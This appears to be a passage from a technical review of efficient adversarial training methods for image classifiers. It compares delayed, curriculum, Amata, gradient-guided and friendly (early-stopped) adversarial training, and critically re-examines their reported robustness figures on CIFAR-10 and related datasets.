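Training the WideResNet on clean images alone took 2.2 hours, so a total of 7.8 hours implies a switch at about epoch 85, more than halfway through training. This schedule requires roughly 850 gradient passes per image, compared with 1,705 for training with PGD-10 throughout.

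The gains in robustness are harder to interpret, because delayed training also leaves fewer epochs in which robust overfitting can develop. Gupta and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 runs with early stopping. On ResNet-18, the advantage of delayed training shrank from 3.4 points to 0.5, and on ResNet-50, delayed training went from a tie to 0.7 points behind. Less overfitting would explain both changes, but not the result on the WideResNet, where the advantage grew from 1.2 points to 4.4. However, the stopping rule was based on the loss on clean test images, so it may have missed the most robust checkpoint of either run.

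### Curriculum adversarial training

In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Du and colleagues (2018) aimed to prevent overfitting as well as save time. When they trained with PGD-7 on CIFAR-10, robust test accuracy peaked at around 45% and then fell while robust training accuracy kept rising, a problem that Rice and colleagues named two years later. Cai and colleagues attributed it to using a strong attack from the first epoch.

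Their remedy divides training into lessons numbered from 0 to K, with K = 7 on CIFAR-10. Lesson 0 uses clean images, and lesson l uses PGD with l steps of size ε/l. The attack starts from the unaltered image, so the farthest it can move is exactly ε, whatever the number of steps. After each epoch, the method attacks a set of validation images with every attack used so far, from 0 to l steps, and counts the images that the model classifies correctly under all of them. If this count hasn't improved for ten epochs, the method restores the best weights and starts the next lesson.

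If all eight lessons were equally long, the average would be 3.5 steps, or 4.5 passes per visit, against 8 for PGD-7. The patience rule offsets part of this reduction because each lesson ends with ten epochs that the method discards. Over lessons 0 to 7, these epochs add up to 360 passes per image, enough for 45 epochs of PGD-7. The validation attacks require additional passes.

The lessons alone did not improve robustness. Cai and colleagues found that the network lost robustness to the attacks from earlier lessons as it trained on later ones. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, a ResNet-50 reached almost 100% accuracy against 6-step and 7-step attacks after lesson 7. During lesson 9, its accuracy against the 6-step attack fell below 10%.

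A robust network couldn't forget in this way, because if no change within the radius fools it, an attack with any number of steps will fail. The network had probably learned to resist only particular attacks. With l steps of ε/l from a fixed start, a pixel's change normally takes one of only l + 1 values. The values for six steps and for seven overlap only at −ε and +ε. Wong and colleagues suspected that a similar lack of variety causes the collapse in FGSM training. In another SVHN result consistent with this, a DenseNet-161 that Cai and colleagues trained with 10-step PGD throughout scored 88% under the 10-step attack but 9% with 50 steps and 5% with 100. More steps therefore don't protect a network from overfitting to its training attack if the attack varies too little.

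To prevent forgetting, Cai and colleagues split each batch in lesson l equally among images attacked with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to l steps. This also reduces computation, since the average number of steps falls from l to l/2.

Their last component is quantization, which rounds each pixel value of a test image to one of 16 levels (4 bits) before the image enters the network. This defence is applied at inference time, so it can be added to any trained network.

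### Where the curriculum's gain comes from

Cai and colleagues tested the components separately on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255. The figures below give the percentage of test images that ResNet-50 classified correctly under every attack. The attacks were PGD with 1 to 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and attacks built on other networks.

| Training | Without quantization | With quantization |
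|---|---|---|
| PGD-7 throughout | 45.39 | 46.27 |
| Curriculum | 41.09 | 62.78 |
| Batch mixing without a curriculum | 38.69 | 39.90 |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85 | 65.93 |

The full method beats ordinary adversarial training by more than 20 points, but only with quantization. Without quantization, the curriculum loses four points, and the curriculum with mixing leaves the network with almost no defence against attack. That network kept 73.36% accuracy against attacks of up to seven steps, so it had again learned to resist only the attacks used in its training. DenseNet-161 showed the same pattern, with 1.20% before quantization and 69.27% after.

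Quantization improves ordinary adversarial training by less than one point but the full method by 63. With 16 levels, neighbouring levels are about 16/255 apart, twice the attack radius, so an attack can move a pixel by at most one level and leaves many pixels unchanged. Cai and colleagues argue that rounding makes strong and weak attacks produce the same results, so the network has already seen in training what it faces in testing.

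Gradient masking would produce the same table. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack on the whole system gets no useful direction. An attack that ignores the rounding may rely on fine differences between pixels that the rounding erases. Both attacks can miss images that would fool the rounded network. An attack that accounts for the rounding, for instance by treating it as the identity function when computing gradients, might find them.

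Masking is likely because almost every test image has an adversarial example within the radius once the rounding is removed. The 65.93% result, which used only CIFAR-10 images, is also suspiciously close to the 65.88% that Gowal and colleagues reached two years later with a much larger network and additional images. The attack suite offers some protection against a false result, because it includes attacks built on other networks and counts the defence as failing on an image if any attack succeeds. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that others had broken quantization when it was the only defence. Testing with attacks designed for the rounding would show how much of the gain is real.

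Wang and colleagues later re-tested curriculum adversarial training on a Wide ResNet in their FOSC paper. The trained network scored 46.06% under PGD-20 and 42.28% under their 30-step Carlini–Wagner attack. Mądry and colleagues' published network scored 45.8% and 46.8%, and its clean accuracy was almost ten points higher, at 87.3%. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* repeats these figures for comparison, so its table is not a second test.

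Wang and colleagues don't fully specify which components the re-test included. They say only that the baseline trains with a gradually increasing number of PGD steps and takes its other settings from the original paper. The results look most like the curriculum on its own. Robust accuracy is close to the 41.09% in the ablation and far from 65.93%. Clean accuracy was 77.43%, against 88.49% for the full method on ResNet-50, and batch mixing probably raises clean accuracy because it keeps some clean images in every batch. If the re-test used only the curriculum, it confirms that a rising step count gives little or no robustness by itself, but it doesn't test the complete defence.

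### Amata and its linear schedule

Amata, the method of Ye and colleagues, replaces the lessons with a steady rise:

$$K_t = K_{\min} + (K_{\max} - K_{\min})\,\frac{t}{T}, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\tau}{K_t}$$

Here t is the epoch, T the number of epochs and τ a constant. On CIFAR-10, τ is 20/255, and the attack goes from two steps of 10/255 at the start of training to about ten steps of 2/255 at the end. The steps can therefore move a pixel by at most 20/255 in total throughout training, but later attacks correct their direction more often.

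In the two-pixel example, with a reach of 2, four steps of 0.5 found the maximum, while two steps of 1 ended where they had started. On a linear loss, the two coarse steps would also have reached the maximum. Amata assumes the loss is close to linear early in training and becomes more curved later, which is consistent with the loss surfaces Ye and colleagues plotted.

Amata raises the number of steps from 2 to 10, averaging 6, so it takes 7 passes per visit against 11 for PGD-10, a saving of 36%. The measured saving was similar, at 38%, with Amata taking 14,309 seconds and PGD-10 taking 23,108 over 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. Ye and colleagues nevertheless claim similar or better robustness in "around 1/3 to 1/2 the computational time". A schedule would have to average 4.5 steps to halve the passes of PGD-10, and 2.7 to cut them to a third.

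The savings are larger when measured by the time taken to reach a target robust error. Amata got below 55% on CIFAR-10 in 3,045 seconds, 44% of the 6,944 seconds that PGD-10 needed. If both runs followed the 100-epoch schedule, PGD-10 reached the target at about epoch 30 and Amata at about epoch 33, so Amata saved time because its early epochs used fewer attack steps. Its robust accuracy rose further in the later epochs, which used more steps and took longer.

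The training time saved also depends on the attack used for testing. On MNIST, Amata needed 28% of the PGD-40 training time to reach 96% accuracy under PGD-20, but around 60% to reach the same accuracy under PGD-60.

| Data | Comparison method | Amata's schedule | Robust (%), comparison | Robust (%), Amata | Amata's time, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD-40 | 5 to 40 steps | 90.56 | 91.47 | 64% |
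| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 2 to 10 steps | 47.31 | 47.62 | 62% |
| Caltech256 | PGD-20 | 10 to 20 steps | 28.5 | 28.3 | about 70% |
| ImageNet | "Free" training, 4 repeats per batch | 2 to 4 repeats | 31.5 | 31.2 | 72% |

Robust accuracy on the last three datasets is measured under PGD-20. The ImageNet time is how long training took to reach 30% accuracy under attack, and the other times are for complete runs. Caltech256 contains 30,607 photographs in 257 categories. On ImageNet, Ye and colleagues applied the schedule to the number of times "free" training repeats each batch. Robust accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the comparison method's on every dataset, which supports using coarse attacks early in training. But differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points could easily change sign with another random seed or under AutoAttack.

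In longer runs, Addepalli and colleagues raised the number of attack steps from two to five while also increasing the attack radius. If the number of steps rose evenly, it averaged 3.5, or 4.5 passes for each attacked version of an image.

### How strong must the last attacks be?

Ye and colleagues also trained a network with two steps throughout, and it scored only 31.70% under PGD-20. Amata, which also starts with two steps, scored 16 points higher, but its stronger late attacks may not explain the whole difference. The stated step size for PGD training on CIFAR-10 is 2/255, so two such steps can move a pixel by at most 4/255, half the radius. The two-step network's high clean accuracy, 90.16%, also suggests that its training attack was too weak.

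Jia and colleagues let their two-step attack move up to 8/255 and kept 91% of the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD-10 training. Strong attacks late in training are therefore useful but not necessary, provided that the weak attacks can cross the allowed range. In the curriculum experiments, the network trained with seven-step attacks and mixing had almost no robustness against attacks it hadn't seen, so a higher step count at the end of training isn't sufficient.

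On SVHN, two further lessons erased nearly all of the model's resistance to the six-step attack. This forgetting supports one part of the premise, that late attacks matter more than early ones.

### The schedule as a control problem

Ye and colleagues justify the rising schedule with optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time at the lowest cost. The system is the network's weights, and the controls u are the number of attack steps and their size. For one training image, the problem is

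$$\min_{u}\;\Phi(\theta_T) + \gamma\int_0^T K_s\,ds \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{d\theta_s}{ds} = -\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta_s,\, x+\delta(\theta_s,u_s),\, y\big)$$

Φ is the loss on attacked images at the end of training, and γ is the penalty for each attack step. The integral is the total penalty for the steps taken during training. The constraint requires the weights to move, at every moment, so as to reduce the loss on whatever image the current attack produces. The best schedule minimises the final loss plus the total penalty.

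Pontryagin's maximum principle, a classical result, gives a condition that any best schedule must meet. At each moment, its controls must maximise the benefit of the current weight change for the final loss, minus the price of the attack. Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, so Ye and colleagues solve it for a toy loss with one weight θ and one input x:

$$L(\theta, x) = \frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{\theta^2+1}$$

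The clean input is x = 0, and the attack can move x freely. The loss is highest at x = θ, where it equals θ²/2, so robust training drives θ towards 0. Meanwhile, the curvature of the loss in x, which is 2/(θ² + 1) in size, increases. Plain gradient steps, without the sign or the projection, then need a smaller step size, and the best one is (θ² + 1)/2. Ye and colleagues hold the step size times the number of steps at τ, so the number of steps has to rise:

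$$K = \frac{2\tau}{\theta^2+1}$$

With τ = 10 and θ starting at 2, for example, the schedule rises from 4 steps towards 20.

This example is a weaker argument for adding steps than it appears. At the clean input, the gradient with respect to x is 2θ/(θ² + 1). A step of size (θ² + 1)/2 moves x by θ, so the first step reaches the maximum and later steps do nothing. The number of steps rises only because τ is fixed. If the number of steps were free to vary, a single step of decreasing size would be enough throughout. The example therefore supports decreasing the step size, but the case for more steps has to come from experiments on real networks.

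Ye and colleagues also use the maximum principle to derive a score, C, for comparing schedules. An attack's value is the squared length of the weight gradient it produces, minus γ for every step, and C measures how far a schedule falls below the best choice. On MNIST, with γ set to 0.04, C was 0.54 for Amata with 5 to 40 steps and 1.20 for PGD-40. Amata averages 17.5 fewer steps, which reduces its step penalty by 0.70. That is about the whole difference between the two scores, so the comparison mainly reflects the number of steps. The score is more informative about weak attacks. PGD-10 had a much worse score of 7.82 despite its smaller step penalty, and only 68.07% robust accuracy.

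Ye and colleagues tried one other shape on MNIST, an exponential curve that rises quickly and then flattens, but it brought no improvement at any of the rates they tested. It also takes more steps than a linear schedule because it lies above the straight line between its two ends. A schedule that rises later than the straight line would take fewer steps, and delayed adversarial training is an extreme case. With a switch to PGD-10 at epoch 85 of 155, it averages about 4.5 attack steps over the run, compared with 6 for Amata.

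### Letting the gradient decide when to add steps

With a fixed schedule, someone must choose when to strengthen the attack. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* criticizes curriculum adversarial training for having no principled way to decide this. The criticism is a little harsh, because the patience rule responds to validation accuracy, although the choice of ten epochs is arbitrary.

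In *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a similar complaint about their own schedules. These build on "free" training, starting with one repeat of each batch and adding more. One schedule adds a repeat every three epochs, and the other adds one whenever training accuracy exceeds 40%. Both worked on CIFAR-10, but the accuracy threshold had to be lowered to 20% for the harder CIFAR-100. Adjusting the rule for each dataset requires some knowledge of the task in advance.

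Their automatic version, M-DEAT, instead monitors the image gradients, which training computes anyway. It sums the L1 norms of these gradients over each epoch and sets a threshold equal to the second epoch's total multiplied by a factor γ of 1 or 1.01. When a later total exceeds the threshold, M-DEAT adds a repeat and resets the threshold from the new total.

Wang and colleagues argue that a small gradient means the attack is close to a local maximum, so the attack should be strengthened when the gradient grows. This holds for a maximum inside the allowed region, where the gradient is zero, but it can fail for one at the edge. In the two-pixel example, the gradient's L1 norm is 3.5 at the maximum, (1, −1), and 1.5 at the clean image. FOSC avoids this error by subtracting the part of the gradient that points out of the allowed region. Wang and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation, since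 it bounds how fast the gradient can change by comparing the attacked image with a point where the gradient is zero.

The rule gave mixed results in practice. The table shows 50-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. The margin attack is PGD-20 on the margin loss.

| Training | Clean (%) | PGD-100 (%) | Margin attack (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 81.99 | 45.77 | 45.74 | 40.3 |
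| "Free", 4 repeats | 85.00 | 45.64 | 46.55 | 81.7 |
| M-DEAT | 84.57 | 47.81 | 47.58 | 100.5 |
| "Free", 6 repeats | 82.49 | 48.16 | 47.42 | 122.4 |
| PGD, steps added by the gradient rule | 80.82 | 49.12 | 48.13 | 144.1 |
| PGD-7 | 80.07 | 49.03 | 47.95 | 158.8 |

M-DEAT roughly matched "free" training with six repeats in 18% less time. When applied to PGD, the rule preserved robustness but cut training time by only 9%, to 144.1 minutes. At the speed of the PGD-7 run, that is about 7.3 passes per visit, so the rule must have averaged more than six attack steps. A steady rise from one step to seven would have averaged four.

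With MART, a loss that gives misclassified images more weight, the rule added steps too slowly rather than too quickly. Training time fell from 147.7 minutes to 52.1, but accuracy under PGD-100 fell from 54.23% to 48.98%. This dependence on the loss weakens the claim that the rule needs no knowledge of the task.

On a very short schedule, adding repeats brought no clear benefit over a single attack step. M-DEAT trained the same network for 11 epochs in 6.0 minutes and scored 43.38% under PGD-100 and 43.36% under the margin attack. Random-start FGSM took 5.6 minutes and scored 43.86% and 43.04% under the same two attacks.

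The gradient total may be more useful as a warning of catastrophic overfitting. Wang and colleagues provoked this failure by training with FGSM steps of 12/255 at a constant learning rate. The total rose sharply at epoch 23, just as the network lost its robustness to PGD. They then tried stopping training when the total began to rise unusually fast. Over five seeds, the networks averaged 41.80% accuracy under PGD-100, compared with 40.47% when they used Wong and colleagues' PGD-5 check to decide when to stop, and the results varied less between seeds. Training ended about four epochs earlier on average than with the PGD-5 check, and clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower.

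## Stopping the attack once the image is misclassified

A schedule gives every image in an epoch the same number of attack steps, although the network misclassifies some images after one step and still classifies others correctly after ten. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues introduced friendly adversarial training, which ends each attack at or soon after the step at which the network misclassifies the image. They mainly wanted to avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training usually causes, but the method also shortens attacks.

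### Friendly examples and worst cases

Instead of the worst case, Zhang and colleagues look for the point within the radius that has the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies by a margin ρ:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta, x', y) - \min_{k} L(\theta, x', k) \ge \rho$$

The subtracted term is the loss the network would have if its top prediction were the correct label. With cross-entropy, the difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted class's probability to the correct class's probability. A margin of 0.7 therefore means the network gives the wrong class about twice the probability of the correct one.

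A friendly example lies just across the decision boundary, whereas a worst-case example may lie far beyond it. If the network classifies every point within the radius correctly, no friendly example exists, and the method uses the highest-loss point it can find.

### Early-stopped PGD, line by line

The search algorithm is a small change to PGD. K is the maximum number of steps, and τ is the number of extra steps allowed after misclassification.

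1. Start at the unaltered image.
2. If the attack has already taken K steps, stop.
3. Run the network on the current image. If the prediction is wrong and τ is 0, stop.
4. If the prediction is wrong and τ is above 0, reduce τ by one.
5. Take an ordinary PGD step, project back into the radius, and return to line 2.

With τ = 0, an image that the network misclassifies before any attack is used for training unaltered. An image that the network keeps classifying correctly receives all K steps, as in standard adversarial training. The count of extra steps never resets, so if an extra step makes the network classify the image correctly again, the attack continues with only the extra steps that remain. Setting τ = K gives plain PGD-K.

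Zhang and colleagues describe τ times the step size as an approximation to ρ. The approximation is loose because τ times the step size is a distance in pixel values, while ρ is a difference in losses, and how they relate depends on the size of the gradient.

Suppose the network in the two-pixel example misclassifies the image once the loss reaches 0.8. With half-steps from (0, 0), the attack first succeeds after its second step.

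| τ | Steps taken | End point (a, b) | Loss | Passes, with weight update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | (1, −1) | 2 | 5 |

A true friendly example with no margin would have a loss of exactly 0.8, for instance at (0.8, 0). The algorithm overshoots because it moves in whole steps and never backtracks to find a lower loss. Two extra steps are enough to reach the worst case here, so if the steps are long, even a small τ can remove the difference between friendly and standard training.

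### Mixed classes in hidden layers

Zhang and colleagues argue that worst-case examples make training needlessly difficult. A long attack can push images of one class so far past the boundary that they land among images of another. The network then has to give different labels to inputs it represents in nearly the same way. They call this overlap cross-over mixture, and say it may be visible only in the hidden layers of deep networks.

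To show this, they trained an 8-layer network on clean CIFAR-10 photographs of birds and deer, then added attacked versions of the images. They projected the seventh layer's outputs into two dimensions. The two classes were separate for clean images, heavily mixed after the full PGD-20 attack, and much less mixed when the attack stopped at the first misclassification. A larger network trained on all ten classes showed the same pattern.

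These plots show that the mixing is real, but not that it harms training. A layer near the output has to represent a confidently misclassified image much like the wrong class, or the network wouldn't predict that class. A network that has so far trained mostly on clean images also has representations that an attack can easily move a long way. At 8/255 the mixing can't do severe harm, since PGD-10 training works well there.

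The experiments at larger radii are more convincing. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at radii from 0.03 to 0.15 (roughly 8/255 to 38/255) and tested at 8/255. With standard training, robust accuracy rose slightly, then dropped sharply once the training radius passed about 15/255. Friendly training stayed robust at larger radii, although with τ = 3 it also declined beyond about 23/255. That fits the explanation, since longer attacks should bring the mixing back.

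However, accuracy under the C&W attack fell for both methods beyond a radius of about 19/255, even when accuracy under PGD rose. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the two attacks searching in different directions. A network that had learned to resist only PGD, or one with partly masked gradients, would produce the same pattern, so the PGD results at the largest radii may overstate robustness.

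### What the risk bound permits

The theoretical argument concerns the adversarial risk, the probability that some change within the radius makes the network misclassify an image. Zhang and colleagues prove that

$$R_{\text{rob}}(\theta) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, X, Y)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[L^*(\theta, X', Y)\big]$$

The first term is the average loss on clean images. In the second term, if the network misclassifies any point within the radius, L* is ρ plus the lowest loss among the misclassified points. Otherwise, L* is the highest loss within the radius. The loss must never be negative and must be at least 1 whenever the prediction is wrong. Cross-entropy with a base-2 logarithm meets both conditions. Zhang and colleagues stress that this bound is tighter than one that always uses the worst-case loss.

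Each image on which the attack can fool the model adds 1 to the count of failures, and any misclassified point has a loss of at least 1, so the average loss at such points can't be lower than the risk. This bound holds for the friendly example, the worst case and every misclassified point in between. It also holds for the basic version of friendly training, which has no clean-loss term, because the clean image is one of the points within the radius.

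Dividing the two-pixel loss by 0.8 makes the loss equal 1 where misclassification starts. The friendly example then has a loss of 1, the end point with τ = 0 has a loss of 1.25, and the worst case has a loss of 2.5. All three are upper bounds on the misclassification error, which counts as 1, and the friendly example gives the tightest bound.

A tighter bound on the risk is not necessarily a better training objective. The tightest bound is the risk itself, which is useless for training because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged. The friendly loss has nearly the same problem. With two classes, an allowed change to a correctly classified image may make the network misclassify it by the margin ρ. The friendly example for such an image has a natural-log cross-entropy of log(1 + e^ρ), whatever the weights, because the lowest permitted loss lies exactly at the margin. Taken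 literally, the objective stays constant for that image until the network resists every such change.

Training still works because each weight update treats the attacked image as fixed and pushes the boundary away from it. Danskin's theorem at least partly justifies this update for worst-case examples. The risk bound doesn't justify it for friendly examples. The bound implies that a network with a low enough friendly loss is robust, but it gives no reason to expect better results than with worst-case examples. It also assumes that the search finds a misclassified point whenever one exists, which PGD can't guarantee.

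### A curriculum that sets its own pace

The stopping rule makes attacks longer as the network improves. At the start of training, one or two steps fool the network on most images, but later the same images take more. Zhang and colleagues counted the backward passes used to generate attacks while training three networks for 100 epochs. For every τ from 0 to 3, friendly training used fewer passes on average than the ten PGD-10 uses. The number rose gradually during training, with small jumps at epochs 60 and 90, when the learning rate dropped.

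The count covers only training images, so it can keep rising during robust overfitting, which the curriculum has no means of noticing.

The saving also shrinks as the model becomes more robust. Suppose that, late in training, half the images survive all ten steps and the other half fail after three. With τ = 0, the average is 6.5 steps, or 7.5 passes per visit including the weight update, which is 32% less than the 11 passes of PGD-10. With τ = 2, the average is 8.5 passes, a saving of 23%. The cycle check from *Stop Walking in Circles!* could end the attack early for many of the images that survive.

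Zhang and colleagues criticize other curricula, but their main experiments also raise τ on a schedule. For the plain version on a Wide ResNet, τ started at 0 and rose to 1 at epoch 50 and 2 at epoch 90. The version based on TRADES had three increases, and the one based on MART had four.

### The effect of extra steps

To choose τ, Zhang and colleagues trained the 8-layer network and ResNet-18 at 8/255 with every value from 0 to 10, five times each. Clean accuracy fell as τ rose. Robust accuracy under FGSM, PGD and C&W rose until τ was about 2, then levelled off. They recommend trying values from 0 to 3.

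This is the cleanest comparison in the paper, because τ = 10 is standard training in the same setup. It indicates that a few extra steps give about the same robustness to these attacks as all ten, with higher clean accuracy. The paper didn't test with AutoAttack, which might have shown robustness still rising beyond τ = 2. Choosing the best checkpoint for each τ would also have shown whether robust overfitting reduced robustness in the runs with longer attacks.

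### Wide ResNet results and a weak baseline

The main results come from Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and tested at a radius of about 8/255. The table gives accuracies as percentages and includes versions of friendly training built on TRADES and MART. The networks trained without TRADES or MART have 32 layers, and the others have 34.

| Loss | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
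| Plain | Standard | 87.30 | 45.80 | 46.80 |
| Plain | Friendly, radius 8/255 | 89.34 | 46.13 | 46.82 |
| Plain | Friendly, radius 16/255 | 87.00 | 49.86 | 48.65 |
| TRADES | Standard | 84.92 | 57.18 | 54.72 |
| TRADES | Friendly, radius 8/255 | 86.38 | 56.65 | 54.51 |
| TRADES | Friendly, radius 16/255 | 84.39 | 57.67 | 54.62 |
| MART | Standard | 83.62 | 58.24 | 53.67 |
| MART | Friendly, radius 8/255 | 86.40 | 57.89 | 52.28 |
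| MART | Friendly, radius 16/255 | 84.39 | 59.13 | 52.85 |

With the plain loss at 8/255, friendly training gains two points of clean accuracy, but its 0.33-point advantage under PGD-20 is smaller than the 0.41-point spread between runs. At 16/255, it gains four points under PGD-20 and loses 0.3 points of clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues say that friendly training outperforms dynamic adversarial training, the FOSC-based method, but under PGD-20 it does so only at 16/255. At 8/255, dynamic training's published accuracy of 48.70% is more than two points higher than friendly training's.

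The four-point gain is hard to attribute to early stopping alone, because the training radius also changed. Gowal and colleagues found that a modest increase in radius also helps standard training. In the ResNet-18 experiments, standard training began to fail around 16/255, so early stopping may make this radius usable. But Zhang and colleagues did not report results for a Wide ResNet trained at 16/255 with full attacks, which would have separated the two effects.

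The baseline is a bigger problem, because Zhang and colleagues copied their standard-training figures from the FOSC paper, and those figures are low. Rice and colleagues reached 53.1% robust accuracy with a much smaller ResNet-18 by training with plain PGD and choosing the checkpoint on held-out images, although their test used ten steps instead of twenty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) reports 87.02% clean accuracy and 57.50% under PGD-20 for a 34-layer Wide ResNet trained with plain PGD. That is the same clean accuracy as friendly training at 16/255, with almost eight points more robustness. The training recipes differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that friendly training is worse, but it does show that 45.80% is a weak baseline.

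The TRADES and MART comparisons are more informative, because Zhang and colleagues tested the published networks and their own with the same attacks. At 8/255, friendly training gained 1.5 and 2.8 points of clean accuracy and lost about half a point or less under PGD-20. Under C&W, it was 0.1 to 1.4 points behind in all four comparisons. In these comparisons, friendly training seems to trade a little robustness for higher clean accuracy.

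### ATES and a rising confidence threshold

Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner (2020) independently proposed a similar method in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*. They called it adversarial training with early stopping (ATES), and P-SAT in a later revision. The method measures the attack's progress by the probability gap, which is the highest probability of any wrong class minus the probability of the correct class. It stops attacking an image when the gap exceeds a threshold λ.

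At λ = 0, the attack stops at the first misclassification, as friendly training does with τ = 0. At λ = 1/3 with two classes, it continues until the probability of the correct class falls below 1/3. At λ = 1, it never stops early, because the gap can't exceed 1.

λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so P-SAT always ends training with the full attack. On the Wide ResNet, one schedule reaches λ = 1 at epoch 50 of 100. By contrast, friendly training on a Wide ResNet with the plain loss never takes more than two extra steps. The threshold also has the same meaning at any step size, whereas one extra step in friendly training can change the network's confidence by a little or a lot.

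Sitawarin and colleagues prove that stopping is optimal when there are two classes. In that case, training under this constraint is equivalent to maximising a loss capped at −log((1 − λ)/2), and once the attack reaches the cap, no further step can raise the capped loss. With more than two classes, the cap changes as the image moves, and the rule is only a heuristic.

They trained the baselines themselves, chose checkpoints by robust accuracy on held-out images, and tested with AutoAttack. The small network for CIFAR is a 20-layer residual network. In the table, "kept" is the AutoAttack accuracy of P-SAT divided by that of standard training.

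| Data and network | Radius | Clean, standard | Clean, P-SAT | AutoAttack, standard | AutoAttack, P-SAT | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 8/255 | 80.67 | 83.99 | 45.19 | 44.54 | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 8/255 | 86.18 | 86.84 | 49.72 | 50.75 | 102% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 8/255 | 51.76 | 57.90 | 21.93 | 22.93 | 105% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 8/255 | 60.77 | 62.95 | 24.54 | 24.56 | 100% |
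| CIFAR-10, small | 16/255 | 63.66 | 66.99 | 23.78 | 22.42 | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 24/255 | 41.68 | 52.58 | 15.21 | 12.24 | 80% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-34 | 16/255 | 49.10 | 72.20 | 28.00 | 31.25 | 112% |
| ImageNette, ResNet-34 | 24/255 | 42.55 | 62.15 | 21.05 | 20.00 | 95% |

Clean accuracy is higher with P-SAT in every row, while robust accuracy is higher in four rows and lower in four. At 8/255, P-SAT loses almost no robust accuracy. At larger radii on CIFAR-10, it raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy. On ImageNette at 16/255, it improves both, probably because standard training performed poorly there, with under 50% clean accuracy.

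The extreme case is MNIST at a radius of 0.45, where standard training got stuck on a network that gave the same output for every image and scored 11.22% with or without an attack. P-SAT reached 97.87% clean accuracy and 58.50% under AutoAttack. Dynamic adversarial training also avoided the problem and scored higher under AutoAttack, at 65.71%, so the benefit here seems to come from an easy start, whatever rule provides it. But on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, dynamic training scored two to four points below standard training under AutoAttack, although it had scored higher than standard training under PGD in its original paper.

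Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the benefits to a smoother loss surface. After the first drop in the learning rate, P-SAT networks had lower curvature with respect to the weights than those from standard training. The researchers expected this to improve generalization, but the evidence is slight. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 2.33 points from training to test images with P-SAT and by 2.42 points with standard training, a difference well within the error margins.

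### Under-attacked images

The main objection to early stopping is that it attacks the hardest images too weakly. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, write that ATES may "under-attack hard samples" and so lower the highest robustness that training can reach. They don't test this, but there is a plausible mechanism. The cross-entropy gradient on the correct class's score has a magnitude of one minus that class's probability. This is about 0.5 just across a boundary between two classes, compared with 0.95 at a worst-case example where the correct class has a probability of 0.05. With early stopping, the images that are easiest to fool therefore produce a weaker correction than they would under a full attack, and at a smaller distance than an attacker could use.

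One reply to this objection is that the attack starts again each time training returns to the image. If the last update moved the boundary past the old stopping point, the next attack has to go further. This works only if training has enough visits left to catch up, so it helps to raise τ or λ over time. Ending with full attacks, as P-SAT does, addresses the objection more fully, and P-SAT's AutoAttack results at 8/255 show no sign of a lower ceiling on robustness. The losses on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and 24/255 suggest that full attacks at the end may not be enough when the radius is large.

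Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, question whether hard images need more correction. They found that attacking a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 changed its output scores less on images where PGD-20 succeeded than on images where it failed. They conclude that training already makes the network too insensitive to changes in these hard images, and that the attack succeeds because the decision boundary lies too close to them.

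If they are right, longer attacks on these images would be the wrong remedy. But an image near the boundary crosses it after a smaller change in scores than a confidently classified image does, so the same pattern could appear without any excess training. Their method adds a term that makes the scores change smoothly along the attack, and they don't test early stopping.

*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues, 2022) independently tested friendly training on CIFAR-10 using Auto-PGD, one of the attack types in AutoAttack. A ResNet trained this way had 81.89% clean accuracy and 52.00% accuracy under attack. A vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, had 92.36% and 25.00%. The ResNet result rules out a collapse like the one seen with FGSM. The transformer's low score is what we would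 expect if the objection were right, but without a transformer trained on full attacks for comparison, we can't tell whether early stopping or the network was responsible.

A later variant shows how misleading PGD can be for methods of this family. Geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training (GAIR-AT) counts the steps needed to fool the network, as friendly training does, but uses the count to weight images instead of to stop the attack. If κ is that number and T the maximum, the weight is

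$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(5(1 - 2\kappa/T)\big)}{2}$$

With a ten-step attack, an image that is misclassified after three steps gets a weight of 0.98, one misclassified after five gets 0.5, and one misclassified after seven gets 0.02. The method thus emphasizes vulnerable images instead of going easy on them, and it nearly ignores robust ones.

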